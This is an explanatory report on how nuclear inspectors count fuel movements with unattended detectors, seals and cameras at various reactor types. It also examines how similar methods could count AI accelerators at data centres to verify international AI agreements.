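| Taking fuel out by an undeclared route | Movement or radiation where there should be none | Cameras, seals and yes/no monitors |
| Altering the building to create a route | Layout differs from the declared design | Design inspections |
| Tampering with an instrument | Damage or other traces | Seals and examination of the equipment |
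| Replacing bundles with dummies | Wrong radiation, or none | Measurements of selected bundles |
| Borrowing bundles from another site | Bundles missing at the other site | Simultaneous inspections |
| Falsifying documents | Records that disagree | Audits and comparison with the counters |

Borrowing means bringing in bundles from another site just before an inspection and returning them afterwards, so that inspectors count them at both sites. Hadfield and colleagues describe how inspectors in Canada made this harder by checking the inventories of all the country's nuclear facilities together each July.

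The bundle counter gives some protection against dummies, because an object that isn't radioactive won't trigger its detectors. But someone could swap a bundle for a dummy after the bundle had reached the bay, so inspectors also have to check the stored fuel.

Inspectors can't check the fuel in the core this way. According to the IAEA booklet, they assume that as many bundles leave the core as enter it unless operating data, cameras or other devices indicate otherwise. At stations with several reactors, the IAEA also used counters for fresh fuel, so it relied less on the operator's figure for bundles loaded.

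### Monitoring the other openings

The IAEA booklet compares the yes/no monitors at fresh-fuel ports and other unused routes to seals, since both show whether something has happened at a place where nothing should. A yes/no monitor is simpler than a bundle counter because no events are expected. It doesn't have to distinguish one bundle from two, since either would be reason to investigate.

Cameras cover larger openings, such as Point Lepreau's vault doors and airlocks. The IAEA's 2011 equipment guide recommends taking pictures often enough to catch any moving item at least twice, so that inspectors can tell which way it was going. If the fastest possible removal kept an item in view for six minutes, the camera would need to take a picture at least every three minutes. Cameras work best in places with little activity, such as storage bays, because few movements there could be mistaken for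 a removal.

Where nuclear material is difficult to reach, the IAEA often covers a plausible route for removing it with two independent devices, so that no single fault or trick would defeat both. A seal and a camera make a good pair, because the camera would still record someone who had learned to copy the seal.

All of this depends on inspectors knowing where the openings are. States have to give the IAEA design information for each facility, and inspectors check the building against it. They can also use a laser scanner that compares a room with an earlier scan and detects structural changes to within millimetres. The IAEA guide gives the example of piping inside heavily shielded rooms.

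### From a total dose to a dated event

The dosimeters at Point Lepreau showed only a total dose, but the electronic detectors that were replacing them in 2000 recorded the time and energy of each event.

To see how much this helps, suppose the background radiation at a port is 0.01 millisieverts (mSv) an hour, inspectors read the dosimeter every 90 days, and one bundle passes a metre away for ten seconds without shielding. The background and the passing time are assumptions, and the bundle's dose rates come from the earlier estimates for the storage port.

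| What happened in the 90 days | Total dose (mSv) | Highest dose rate (mSv an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 21.6 | 0.01 |
| A six-year-old bundle passed | 22.5 | 330 |
| A newly discharged bundle passed | 2,800 | 1,000,000 |

Either instrument would reveal the newly discharged bundle. The old bundle raises the total dose by only 4%, which inspectors could easily attribute to normal variation in the background. But it raises the dose rate to about 33,000 times the background for ten seconds, which an electronic detector would record as an obvious spike. Shielding the bundle would reduce both signals, but hiding the spike would take much more shielding than hiding the change in total dose.

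Even when a dosimeter gives a suspicious reading, inspectors know only that something happened since their last visit. If a nearby camera took a picture every five minutes, they would have about 26,000 pictures to search. If they knew when the event happened, they could go straight to the few relevant pictures and check what the station's records and the bundle counter showed at that time.

The duration and energy of the radiation help rule out innocent explanations. A contaminated tool left near the port might raise the reading for days, whereas a fuel bundle being removed would pass quickly. Caesium-137, a common contaminant, emits gamma rays of about 0.66 MeV, while newly discharged fuel also emits many above 2 MeV. Fuel that has cooled for years is harder to distinguish from contamination this way because it emits far fewer high-energy gamma rays.

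### Protecting the instruments and their data

The electronics of an unattended monitor sit in a tamper-indicating cabinet, which is designed to show whether anyone has opened it. The IAEA often secures such cabinets with a simple metal seal on a wire. It photographs the unique pattern of scratches and solder marks inside each seal before use, then compares the photograph with the seal once it is back at headquarters. The IAEA checks about 20,000 seals a year this way.

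A newer electronic seal sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records when anyone opens the loop. If someone breaks into the housing, the seal erases the secret keys that authenticate its messages, so the intruder can't use them to send false ones. According to the IAEA guide, independent specialists look for weaknesses in all the IAEA's sealing and unattended monitoring systems. The seals provide evidence of tampering but can't physically keep anyone out.

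The data also need protection, especially if they travel over the internet. The instrument uses a secret key to add a digital signature, which becomes invalid if anyone changes the data. This authentication lets the IAEA confirm that a reading is unaltered and came from the right instrument. The signed data must include a time or a running number. Otherwise, someone could record the signal from a quiet day and resend it while fuel was moving, and the signature would still be valid.

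Some data also have to be kept secret from the station's operator. One example in the IAEA guide is a report that an instrument's backup battery has failed, from which an adversary could learn that it was a good time to cut the main power. Inspectorates have reason to hide exact measurements too, because an operator who knew an instrument's margin of error could keep false declarations within it.

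Backup batteries cover short power cuts. On 30 September 2025, an electrical disturbance at Bruce A affected the IAEA's core discharge monitors at Units 2 and 3, according to minutes published by the Canadian regulator, CNSC (2025). Full power returned within two hours. The minutes don't mention whether the monitors lost any data, but Unit 2 was shut down for maintenance and Unit 3 for refurbishment, so normal refuelling was not under way at either. At full power, a reactor there discharges little more than one bundle in two hours on average, but refuelling happens in bursts, so a two-hour gap could hide several pushes.

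The disturbance also affected some of the station's lighting. Cameras need light, so a power failure can impair them and the radiation monitors at the same time. The IAEA has battery-powered lamps for this reason.

Recovering from a long gap in surveillance takes a lot of work because inspectors can no longer rely on what they knew before it. The IAEA booklet estimates that re-establishing the inventory could take up to 30 person-days at a 600 MW CANDU station, compared with two or three at a light-water reactor. Routine inspections of the CANDU station took only 40 to 50 person-days a year.

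### Comparing two counts with the records

Comparing the core discharge monitor with the bundle counter also guards against deliberate deception. If a pair of bundles disappears between the core and the bay, the two counts differ, so the operator's record will disagree with at least one of them. To make all three records agree, someone would have to deceive one of the IAEA's instruments.

This protection is weaker where the two counters share a computer, because someone with access to the computer might be able to change both records so that they still agree. The computer's cabinet and data therefore need especially good protection.

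The order in which the two sides reveal their figures also matters, because an operator that saw the IAEA's count first could adjust its own records to match. The IAEA guide describes an automated system, introduced in 2009, for sharing some instrument data with national authorities. The operator or the authority must first submit an encrypted declaration, and the system releases the IAEA's data only after checking that the declaration is valid. A digital signature and a time stamp make it hard for the sender to deny or replace the declaration later.

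### Fuel on its way to dry storage

These protections did not extend beyond the monitored area, so inspectors had to accompany Point Lepreau's spent fuel to dry storage. If they had only counted the bundles leaving the bay and sealed the silo later, somebody could have swapped the fuel in between, even if inspectors did both steps correctly.

Hadfield and colleagues call these transfers the most labour-intensive safeguards activity at the station. They hoped to replace the escort with instruments, and cited a prototype with radio transmitters and remote monitoring that Argentina's Embalse station was developing with the IAEA and the United States.

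More than twenty years later, Canada was still working on this. *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (Kanasewich) describes a project to install more cameras and unattended monitors for spent-fuel loading and transfers at all of Canada's operating CANDU stations. Inspectors were making about 30 unannounced inspections of these activities a year, and the project might reduce that number. *Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors* (Kent, 2024) describes the new equipment as a complement to unannounced inspections, so some will probably continue.

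Kanasewich, who works for the Canadian regulator, expected the project to take five years and cost several million dollars. Although the reactors are all CANDUs, each site needs different equipment because of their different ages, locations and design changes. The IAEA, the regulator and the operator also have to agree on who pays, and make sure the equipment doesn't interfere with the station's safety.

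### Using the reactor's own data

In 2011, Whitlock and Trask proposed checking fuel movements against the data that operators use to run the reactor. The IAEA could already ask for these data but examined them only when something seemed wrong. Under the proposal, called "Operational Transparency", IAEA software would continuously receive hundreds of signals and reduce them to perhaps fewer than ten warning flags. The signals would include temperatures, pressures, neutron measurements inside the core and the position of the fuelling machines.

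Refuelling leaves traces in many of these signals. Fuel that has been in the core longer contributes less to the chain reaction, so a map of neutron levels helps to show which channels need fresh fuel. The zone levels, which are the amounts of ordinary water in compartments that help to control the reactor's power, also give clues. The software would use both to predict the next refuelling, then compare the prediction with the fuelling machine's movements and the core discharge monitor's record. An inspector would investigate only if the prediction differed significantly from them.

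This could reveal fuel movements that a single counter had missed. The fuelling machine's position would also identify the channel it was visiting. The early neural networks could not do this reliably from radiation signals alone.

Most of the data would come from the operator's own instruments. Encryption protects data after they enter the IAEA's system, but it can't correct a false reading. Whitlock and Trask mark the authentication of this information as an open issue in their diagram of the system.

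Two partial solutions have been proposed. The first is to check the signals against one another, because hundreds of related measurements are hard to fake consistently. If an operator hid a refuelling by changing the recorded position of the fuelling machine, the neutron map would still show the effect of the fresh fuel. The second is to add a timestamp and a distinctive, changing signature to each signal at its source, so that nobody could substitute an old recording or data from elsewhere.

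Neither fully solves the problem. Whitlock and Trask note that the IAEA's software would be much like the software the operator already uses. An operator could therefore use its own models to produce convincing false data, and it would know the reactor better than the inspectors do. A signature could show which sensor sent a reading, but not whether someone had fed the sensor a false input. The core discharge monitor would remain especially valuable because it belongs to the IAEA and gives the software data to compare with the operator's.

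### Facilities that nobody declared

Iraq showed how much a state could hide outside its declared facilities. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had regular IAEA inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the IAEA and a United Nations commission found that it had been secretly developing nuclear weapons. Hadfield and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the rules, under which inspectors verified only the nuclear material that a state had declared and had routine access only to agreed points at declared facilities. They could have counted every declared item correctly without learning about the weapons program.

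Other cases in the early 1990s raised the same problem of completeness. The IAEA couldn't confirm North Korea's first declaration of its nuclear material. In South Africa, which had just given up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA had to verify the initial declaration twice.

The main response was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's governing board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material. At Point Lepreau, staff had to list and describe every building on the site, including a carpenters' shop, three pump-houses and the stores for chlorine and combustible gases. The IAEA also gained access to any part of the site. Preparing the declaration took considerable work, even though Point Lepreau was a simple case with one reactor and no laboratories.

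Inspectors can also swab surfaces or collect soil, water and vegetation, and have the samples tested for tiny traces of nuclear material. According to Hadfield and colleagues, these methods are sensitive enough to reveal undeclared facilities that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. This gives inspectors a second chance to catch someone who has taken bundles past a counter, because extracting the plutonium requires reprocessing, which is likely to leave traces. But inspectors can't sample an entire country, so they need some indication of where to look.

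## What have unattended counters done at other kinds of nuclear facility?

Inspectors also rely on unattended detectors at fuel factories, reprocessing plants and other types of reactor. Klosterbuer and colleagues list 40 Los Alamos systems that were collecting data continuously, or were ready to, in March 1994. Of these, 28 were radiation monitors, which show when a valid movement of nuclear material took place, and 12 were assay systems, which also measure how much material passed. Sixteen of the radiation monitors were the detector stations at Darlington.

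A radiation monitor is enough at a CANDU station because the bundles are sealed and nearly identical. Where the contents of items can vary, the number of items is a poor measure of the amount of material.

### Measuring what is inside

Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility makes mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Some of the material moves around the plant as powder in canisters. Someone could remove a little powder from each canister without changing the number of canisters, so Los Alamos installed assay systems on the routes into and out of the plant.

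These systems count neutrons that arrive almost together. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the rate of these coincidences indicates how much plutonium is present. Menlove (2019), in *Unattended Safeguards Systems for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF) in Japan*, explains that inspectors can't take samples from an automated production line to a separate measuring station, so the instruments have to be part of the line. At the canister counter, the neutrons also trigger a camera that records the canister's identity.

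The IAEA's 2011 equipment guide gives an uncertainty of less than 0.85% for an improved canister counter, for canisters that hold 5 to 16 kg of plutonium. For a 10 kg canister, 0.85% is 85 g. Over 100 of these canisters, independent errors would add up to about 0.85 kg, but errors in the same direction would add up to 8.5 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Correctly counting the canisters avoids this measurement error but can't show whether they are full.

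### Spent-fuel containers at Thorp

Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, dissolved spent fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium. Fuel arrived in transport casks, and staff unloaded it in one pool and moved it through an underwater channel to the main storage pool. Klosterbuer and colleagues describe a pair of ionization chambers in this channel that detected spent fuel and showed which way it was moving, much as the CANDU bundle counter does.

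The items at Thorp were containers. Some were racks of bottles that each held several light-water reactor assemblies, and others were skips of fuel from Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, according to *Unattended System for Monitoring Storage Cask Movement at the Thorp Facility* by Hosier, Insch and colleagues. When the detectors registered spent fuel, they triggered a video system that recorded the container and added the date, time and direction to the picture. Inspectors could then identify the container from the picture.

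This arrangement could not show how many assemblies a container held. If someone had removed one assembly from a full rack, the rest would still have triggered the detectors, so inspectors needed other evidence of the contents.

Hosier and colleagues report that the system had been tested and that Euratom was using and evaluating it. *Unattended system for monitoring skip movement at the Sellafield Facility* (1989) reports that an earlier version had already been field-tested extensively at Sellafield. Euratom evidently found the method practical, but its use of the system is weaker evidence than a measured rate of missed containers would be.

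Fixed detectors cannot track a container after it leaves the channel. For spent fuel that travels by rail, the IAEA has a mobile monitor with neutron and gamma detectors, cameras and satellite positioning. It can run on batteries for more than a week.

### Different loads in one chute at Fugen

The gate monitor at Fugen, a Japanese heavy-water reactor, had to distinguish between several kinds of load. Wenz and colleagues describe its installation in November 1995 on the chute between the refuelling pond and the storage pool. Each fuel assembly was about 4 m long and travelled in a basket through a water-filled pipe at about 6 m a minute. The two groups of detectors were about 3 m apart, so their signals peaked about 30 seconds apart. The monitor took a reading every ten seconds, which was often enough to show which way the basket was moving.

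The shape of the signal also showed which way the fuel was moving. Each basket stopped for about 12 minutes while one handling device released it and another took hold. One end of the assembly was near the detectors during the stop, so the record showed a long plateau and a short, sharp peak. The plateau came before the peak when fuel entered the reactor and after it when fuel left.

To calibrate the monitor, the team recorded a few transfers of each kind of load. The table gives average readings from one fission chamber and one ionization chamber beside the pool.

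| Load | Neutron counts per second | Gamma reading (relative units) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh uranium fuel | 0 | 0.3, from the basket |
| Fresh MOX fuel | 0.1 | 0 |
| Irradiated uranium fuel | 0.6 to 1.2 | 33,000 to 36,000 |
| Irradiated MOX fuel | 10.6 | 34,000 |
| Irradiated cover plug | 0 | 130 |

The two kinds of irradiated fuel gave almost the same gamma reading, but the MOX emitted about ten times as many neutrons. Fresh MOX barely registered in the fission chamber, so the monitor also had more sensitive helium-filled neutron detectors, which recorded about 15 counts a second.

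Each fuel channel had a cover plug that was radioactive at one end and passed through the same chute as the fuel. According to the manual, moving 35 assemblies could produce an estimated 140 events, because each assembly and its plug might go out and come back. A monitor that counted every radioactive object as fuel would report twice the true number of fuel movements. The plugs gave a much weaker gamma signal than the fuel and no neutrons, so inspectors could exclude them.

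The monitor could not count fresh uranium fuel. This fuel emits little radiation, and the water and steel around it absorbed most of that. The monitor detected only contamination on the basket, which it also detected when the basket was empty. An AI accelerator would be even harder to detect this way because it emits no nuclear radiation.

The calibration shows that the other loads are easy to tell apart, but it included too few transfers of each to estimate how often the monitor would make a mistake in routine use. At the time, people still had to identify the loads from graphs.

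### Fast reactors

Joyo and Monju were Japanese fast reactors cooled by liquid sodium. Sodium is opaque, so inspectors couldn't look into the core and count the assemblies. Monju's core had 198 MOX assemblies, surrounded by 172 assemblies of depleted uranium in which the reactor could breed more plutonium.

Fresh MOX fuel already contains plutonium, so a state wouldn't need to irradiate it first. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches For New Fast Reactors* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) gives a goal of detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within one month, compared with three months for the spent fuel at Point Lepreau.

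At Monju, special carts carried the fuel along fixed routes. Fresh assemblies went from the store to a sodium tank outside the reactor vessel, then to the core. Spent assemblies went back to the tank, then to a pool of water. Three types of monitor covered these movements.

| Monitor | Location | Detectors | Time per reading | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance gate monitor | Entrance to the fresh-fuel store | Helium-filled neutron detectors | 20 s | Arrival of fuel and its plutonium content |
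| Ex-vessel monitors | Machine that moves fuel between the tank and the core | Neutron detector and ionization chamber | 60 s | Movements into and out of the core and tank |
| Exit gate monitor | Entrance to the spent-fuel pool | Neutron detector and two ionization chambers | 5 s | Movements into the pool and their direction |

Joyo had similar monitors at its entrance and exit, one for movements into and out of the core, and another along a transport corridor.

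This sequence lets inspectors measure the plutonium once, when the fuel arrives and is easy to assay, and then follow each assembly with simpler monitors. Comparing the neutron and gamma signals along the route also lets them tell apart fresh fuel, spent fuel and irradiated uranium from around the core. Klosterbuer and colleagues class all of these instruments as radiation monitors, although according to the IAEA guide the entrance monitor verifies plutonium content. The same hardware can monitor radiation or verify plutonium content, depending on how inspectors use its data.

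*Safeguards in the prototype fast breeder reactor MONJU* (1994) reports that the monitors and cameras could follow transfers with no inspector present, and that routine inspections were monthly. Monju provided little operating experience because a sodium leak and fire shut it down soon after it started up in 1994. Durst and colleagues still considered its restart uncertain in 2007, but they recommended its safeguards as a basis for those at new fast reactors.

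If monitoring fails at a pebble bed reactor, inspectors can't easily recount the fuel. Boyer, Beddingfield and colleagues (2010) warn in *Pebble Bed Modular Reactor Safeguards* that if inspectors lose track of the fuel and can't re-establish the inventory, the IAEA might miss its detection goals for the rest of the reactor's life. At a CANDU station, inspectors can at least recount the spent fuel in the bay.

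### Half a million pebbles

A pebble-bed reactor burns fuel in graphite balls about the size of tennis balls. The South African design that Boyer and colleagues studied would hold about 450,000 of these pebbles, each with about 9 g of uranium. Pebbles would drop out of the bottom of the core, pass through a measuring station, and return to the top an average of six times before the operator removed them from use. Each day, about 500 fresh pebbles would enter the core and 2,900 used ones would recirculate, at a rate of one used pebble every 30 seconds.

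*Safeguards-system for pebble bed reactors*, an early German plan for the 300 MW THTR reactor, proposed automatic counters where pebbles entered and left the core, in a building laid out so that every pebble had to pass them. In *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting for Pebble Bed Reactors*, Kovacic, Gibbs and colleagues (2023) agree that pebbles are easy to detect and count, but they don't expect American designers to be able to rely on item counting alone.

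One problem is that even a low error rate would produce many errors. If the counters made one mistake in every 1,000 pebbles, they would make about three a day, because 2,900 pebbles are recirculated and 500 retired each day. At the same error rate, a bundle counter at Point Lepreau would miss a pair less than once every three months. Inspectors can investigate a rare discrepancy, but not three a day for decades. The pebbles also have no serial numbers, so nobody could tell which one the counter had missed.

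Each mistake matters much less, though, because a pebble contains so little plutonium. Boyer and colleagues give two estimates for a spent pebble:

- At 0.12 g per pebble, 8 kg of plutonium would take about 66,700 pebbles.
- At 0.154 g per pebble, it would take about 52,000.

At 500 a day, the reactor would retire about 45,500 pebbles in three months, which together would contain less than a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg). If a counter missed one retired pebble in 1,000, the missing plutonium would take almost 300 years to reach that amount. The risk is greater if someone loads pebbles designed to breed plutonium, because about 20,000 of those could yield a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore have to check what kind of pebbles are circulating as well as how many.

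Boyer and colleagues propose treating the reactor partly like a plant that handles powder. Inspectors would accept a small difference between the records and the measured stock, known as material unaccounted for, and use statistics to judge whether it was too large to be an accident. They would count the pebbles and also measure the fuel in bulk. For fresh fuel, they would weigh some of the drums and test samples. The spent-fuel bins would hold up to 620,000 pebbles each and be too radioactive to enter, so inspectors would lower an instrument through a tube to measure how full each bin was.

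The paper suggests combining the errors of the two methods "in quadrature" (the square root of the sum of their squares) to get a smaller uncertainty than either method gives alone, but quadrature gives a larger one. If the count were accurate to within 500 pebbles and the bulk measurement to within 5,000, the combined uncertainty would be about 5,025. A weighted average of two independent estimates would reduce the uncertainty, but only from 500 to about 498. The bulk measurement is more useful as an independent check and as a way to recover if the counter fails. If the uncertainty approached a significant quantity, the operator might have to shut down the reactor and empty the core.

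Inspectors could return to counting items if spent pebbles were kept in sealed containers. Kovacic and colleagues modelled a canister of 2,000 spent pebbles and calculated that it would hold about 248 g of plutonium. A significant quantity would fill about 32 canisters, which inspectors could number, seal and count. But they would still have to verify each canister's contents when the operator closed it.

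### What made counting easy or hard

Fuel had to follow a narrow route at all these sites, so this can't explain why some were harder than others. The table compares the features that differed.

| Site | Item | What made counting easier | What made it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorp | Container of spent fuel | Strong radiation and an identity that a camera could record | Contents could vary |
| Fugen | Fuel assembly | Few transfers, with distinctive signals from most loads | Fresh uranium gave no usable signal, and plugs used the same chute |
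| Monju | Fuel assembly | Fixed carts and an assay on arrival | Sodium hid the fuel and made recounting difficult |
| Pebble-bed reactor | Graphite pebble | Machines could handle pebbles one at a time | Huge numbers, no serial numbers and inaccessible storage |

A detector could register an item only if the item's signal was strong enough, as the fresh uranium at Fugen shows. For items it could register, the number of movements mattered more than their speed, because inspectors had to be able to investigate each discrepancy. A monitoring failure would be more serious if inspectors could not recount the stock. Monju's core held only 370 assemblies, compared with 4,560 bundles at Point Lepreau, but a long gap in monitoring could have been harder to recover from at Monju.

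## How could accelerators entering or leaving a data center be counted?

A bundle counter works because spent fuel emits gamma rays that are strong and hard to imitate. An accelerator that is switched off emits no penetrating radiation that would identify it. A running one gives off heat and radio noise, but accelerators are switched off when they are moved. A counter at the entrance to a data center would therefore have to read a label on the accelerator, make an image of it, or switch it on and query its identity.

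Much of the equipment for this already exists, though mostly for other purposes.

| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Can it run unattended? | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | The identity on a label | Forged labels and undeclared chips | No, someone has to find and read them | In use for inventories and inspections |
| Radio tags | Tags that pass a reader | Chips with no tag, or a shielded one | Yes | In use in warehouses and shops |
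| Cameras at doors | People, trolleys and crates, and their direction | The contents of closed containers | Yes, with later review | In use at nuclear sites |
| Scales and X-rays | Weight, shape and internal layout | Whether a chip works | Partly | In use for cargo, and used on vehicles at missile plants |
| Seals on racks | Whether anyone has opened the rack | What someone put in or took out | Yes, between inspections | In use at nuclear sites, proposed for AI chips |
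| Attestation | A secret key inside a powered chip | Chips that are off, in transit or undeclared | Yes | Keys exist in some chips, but their security is uncertain |

Accelerators are also much easier to carry than fuel. Spent fuel is so radioactive that moving it takes heavy machinery and shielding, but someone could carry an accelerator out in a rucksack.

### Serial numbers and tags

A serial number identifies an individual item, which a bundle counter can't do. If an accelerator is missing, inspectors can tell which one, look up when someone last saw it, and recognize it if it turns up elsewhere.

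The numbers are hard to read because accelerators sit inside servers, so inspectors would normally check a random sample instead of opening every machine. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing, a sample of n chips will include at least one missing chip with a probability of about 1 − (1 − f)^n. If a data center declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. If only 100 were missing, that probability would fall to 26%, and inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips to raise it back to 95%. They would also need a reliable list to sample from, and sampling can't reveal chips that were never on the list.

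Labels are easy to forge, so an inspector who only counts boxes and reads stickers can be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to smuggle AI servers to China and deceived inspectors with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved the labels.

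They also propose a check that needs no visit. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. This tests whether owners can still produce the selected chips, but it doesn't count the rest. Staff would also have to recognize a replica or a chip with a swapped label.

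Radio tags would let accelerators be counted without opening servers. A reader at a door could register each tag that passed, and two readers in a row could show its direction, as a pair of detectors does for fuel at the storage bay. But a thief could evade the readers by peeling off the tag and leaving it in the rack, or by wrapping the accelerator in metal foil to block its signal. Spent fuel is harder to hide because its radiation can't be separated from it and takes far more than foil to block.

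### Cameras, scales and X-rays

A camera at a door can run unattended and show which way a trolley is moving, but it can't show what is inside a closed crate. Reviewing the pictures would also be harder than at a nuclear site. The camera at Thorp recorded only when spent fuel passed, but a motion sensor at a data center would trigger the camera for every person, spare part and delivery.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest installing fixed cameras like the IAEA's, both inside and around the data center. Each camera would hold a digital certificate to prove which device took the pictures, and would be in view of at least one other camera, so that any tampering would be filmed. They worry most that an operator could replace the live video with a convincing AI-generated version. As a further safeguard, they point to a nuclear system called the Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking, which uses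 laser scanners to create a virtual perimeter around guarded items. Someone hiding a movement would have to fool the scanners and the cameras at the same time. The curtain would show that something had crossed the perimeter, but not whether it was an accelerator.

X-rays could show what is inside a crate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites a precedent from arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could stay outside a former missile factory for up to 13 years. They could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it.

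Missiles are large, so inspectors could ignore small vehicles. A data center would have to send every bag and toolbox through the scanner, as an airport does, and make sure nobody could walk around it.

The images would also need interpretation. Scher and colleagues warn that a chip's function and capabilities are hard to tell from the outside, although current AI chips are recognizable by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory. An X-ray might show the memory stacks beside the main processor. It would not distinguish a working accelerator from a broken one, but that may not matter, because under the draft treaty broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction. A good replica, however, would be wrongly counted as an accelerator.

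Weighing servers adds little by itself. If a server with eight accelerators weighs 130 kg and each accelerator, with its heat sink, weighs 2 kg, removing one would lower the weight by about 1.5%. A good scale would easily detect that change, but a thief could hide it by putting 2 kg of metal in the accelerator's place.

### Seals on racks

Seals reduce the number of items to count. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 accelerators in one rack. If inspectors counted the accelerators and then sealed the rack, they could treat it as a single item, and a data center with 100,000 accelerators would have about 1,400 racks to check. Inspectors could treat Kovacic and colleagues' canisters of spent pebbles the same way. The accelerators could keep running in a sealed rack, since cables and pipes supply power, cooling and data without anyone opening it.

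But the seal would show only that someone had opened the rack, not what they did. Technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts, so each repair would need an inspector, a camera or a recount before the rack was sealed again. The seal would also have to cover every opening large enough for an accelerator, including the back.

The IAEA's seals are available now, but adapting them to computer hardware would take some work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that tamper-evident protection for AI chips, a category that includes seals, special packaging and video surveillance, would take one to five years. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but others would require new ones.

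### Asking a powered chip to identify itself

Attestation comes closest to giving an accelerator a signal of its own. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key. A verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key. The random number is different each time, so a recording of an earlier answer won't work. A valid answer shows that something holding that key was switched on and connected at that moment.

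The key is the weak point, because if someone extracts it, another device can answer in the chip's place and the original can be moved anywhere. Scher and Thiergart write that Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but they doubt that existing chips could resist a well-equipped state with physical access to them. They estimate that secure chip identification would take one to three years. One alternative is to put the accelerator and a separate security processor in an enclosure that disables the accelerator if anyone breaks in. Inspectors could fit these enclosures to existing chips, but they would first need to find the chips.

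The time a chip takes to reply to a server's query also limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the query was sent, the chip is no more than 100 km from the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of this check has worked on H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own. They put the cost at less than $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of servers. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location verification on exported AI chips.

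This is precise enough in many cases to tell one country from another, but not to tell whether a chip is inside or outside a building. Carrying a chip 10 m out of the building would change the round-trip time by only a tenth of a microsecond, far less than the normal variation in network delays. Chips also can't answer while they are in a crate or a warehouse, so the method can't track them during the journeys that a door counter is supposed to record.

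Attestation is better suited to taking inventory of the chips already installed. A verifier could query every declared chip at about the same time, which would stop an operator from moving chips between sites to have them counted twice. If a chip failed to respond, the verifier would know which one to look for, but not whether it was broken, unplugged or stolen. The verifier would not query undeclared chips, so finding those would still require monitoring what passes through the door or searching the building.

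A verifier could combine the two by requiring staff to plug in every accelerator at a station beside the door before it entered or left. The station would record which accelerator was passing through, when, and in which direction. But this would slow down deliveries, and the station couldn't identify a broken accelerator. The verifier would also need cameras or a scanner to catch anyone who skipped the station.

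### What the main AI proposals say about counting

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, lists ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and training runs. One involves counting chips during on-site inspections, when inspectors would record chip identifiers and compare them with a declared inventory. Its nuclear precedents are the IAEA's numbered seals and New START, a treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year to count each other's weapons. The survey also includes continuous monitoring by inspectors who stay at a site all the time, but none of its ten methods uses an unattended counter at a door.

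A report by Scher and Thiergart comes closer to counting chips as they enter or leave. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Countries would first declare their data centers and keep a register of the chips in them, and inspectors would count the chips and check a random sample of identifiers. To make sure the chips stayed there, the report proposes cameras inside the building and "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring", in which all materials would go in and out through designated openings that both sides watched. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, adds that inspectors could begin visits and camera monitoring almost immediately.

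A bundle counter also depends on designated openings, but Scher and Thiergart's proposal is otherwise different. They cite START, an earlier treaty on nuclear weapons, as their model, and their purpose is to prevent theft. They expect ordinary fences and cameras to be good enough if both sides can monitor them. They don't specify an instrument that would recognize each accelerator and update a total as it enters or leaves, or an acceptable rate of missed and false counts.

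The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues turns this approach into rules for any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to move such groups into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. It would also have to announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors could observe the transfer.

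These rules would produce records to compare with a door count, like the station's records at Point Lepreau. But the draft relies on inspectors to observe the transfers. It mentions the IAEA's unattended equipment as a precedent for monitoring what chips are doing, rather than for observing transfers. The commentary quotes IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. It doesn't explain how a radiation sensor counts fuel, or what would count chips instead.

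*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that the IAEA uses and discusses three at length, none of which is an unattended instrument. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemized report of all the nuclear material at a facility. The AI equivalent would be a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" that listed a data center's chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand one. The other two tools are a database of public information and a scheme for voluntary reporting.

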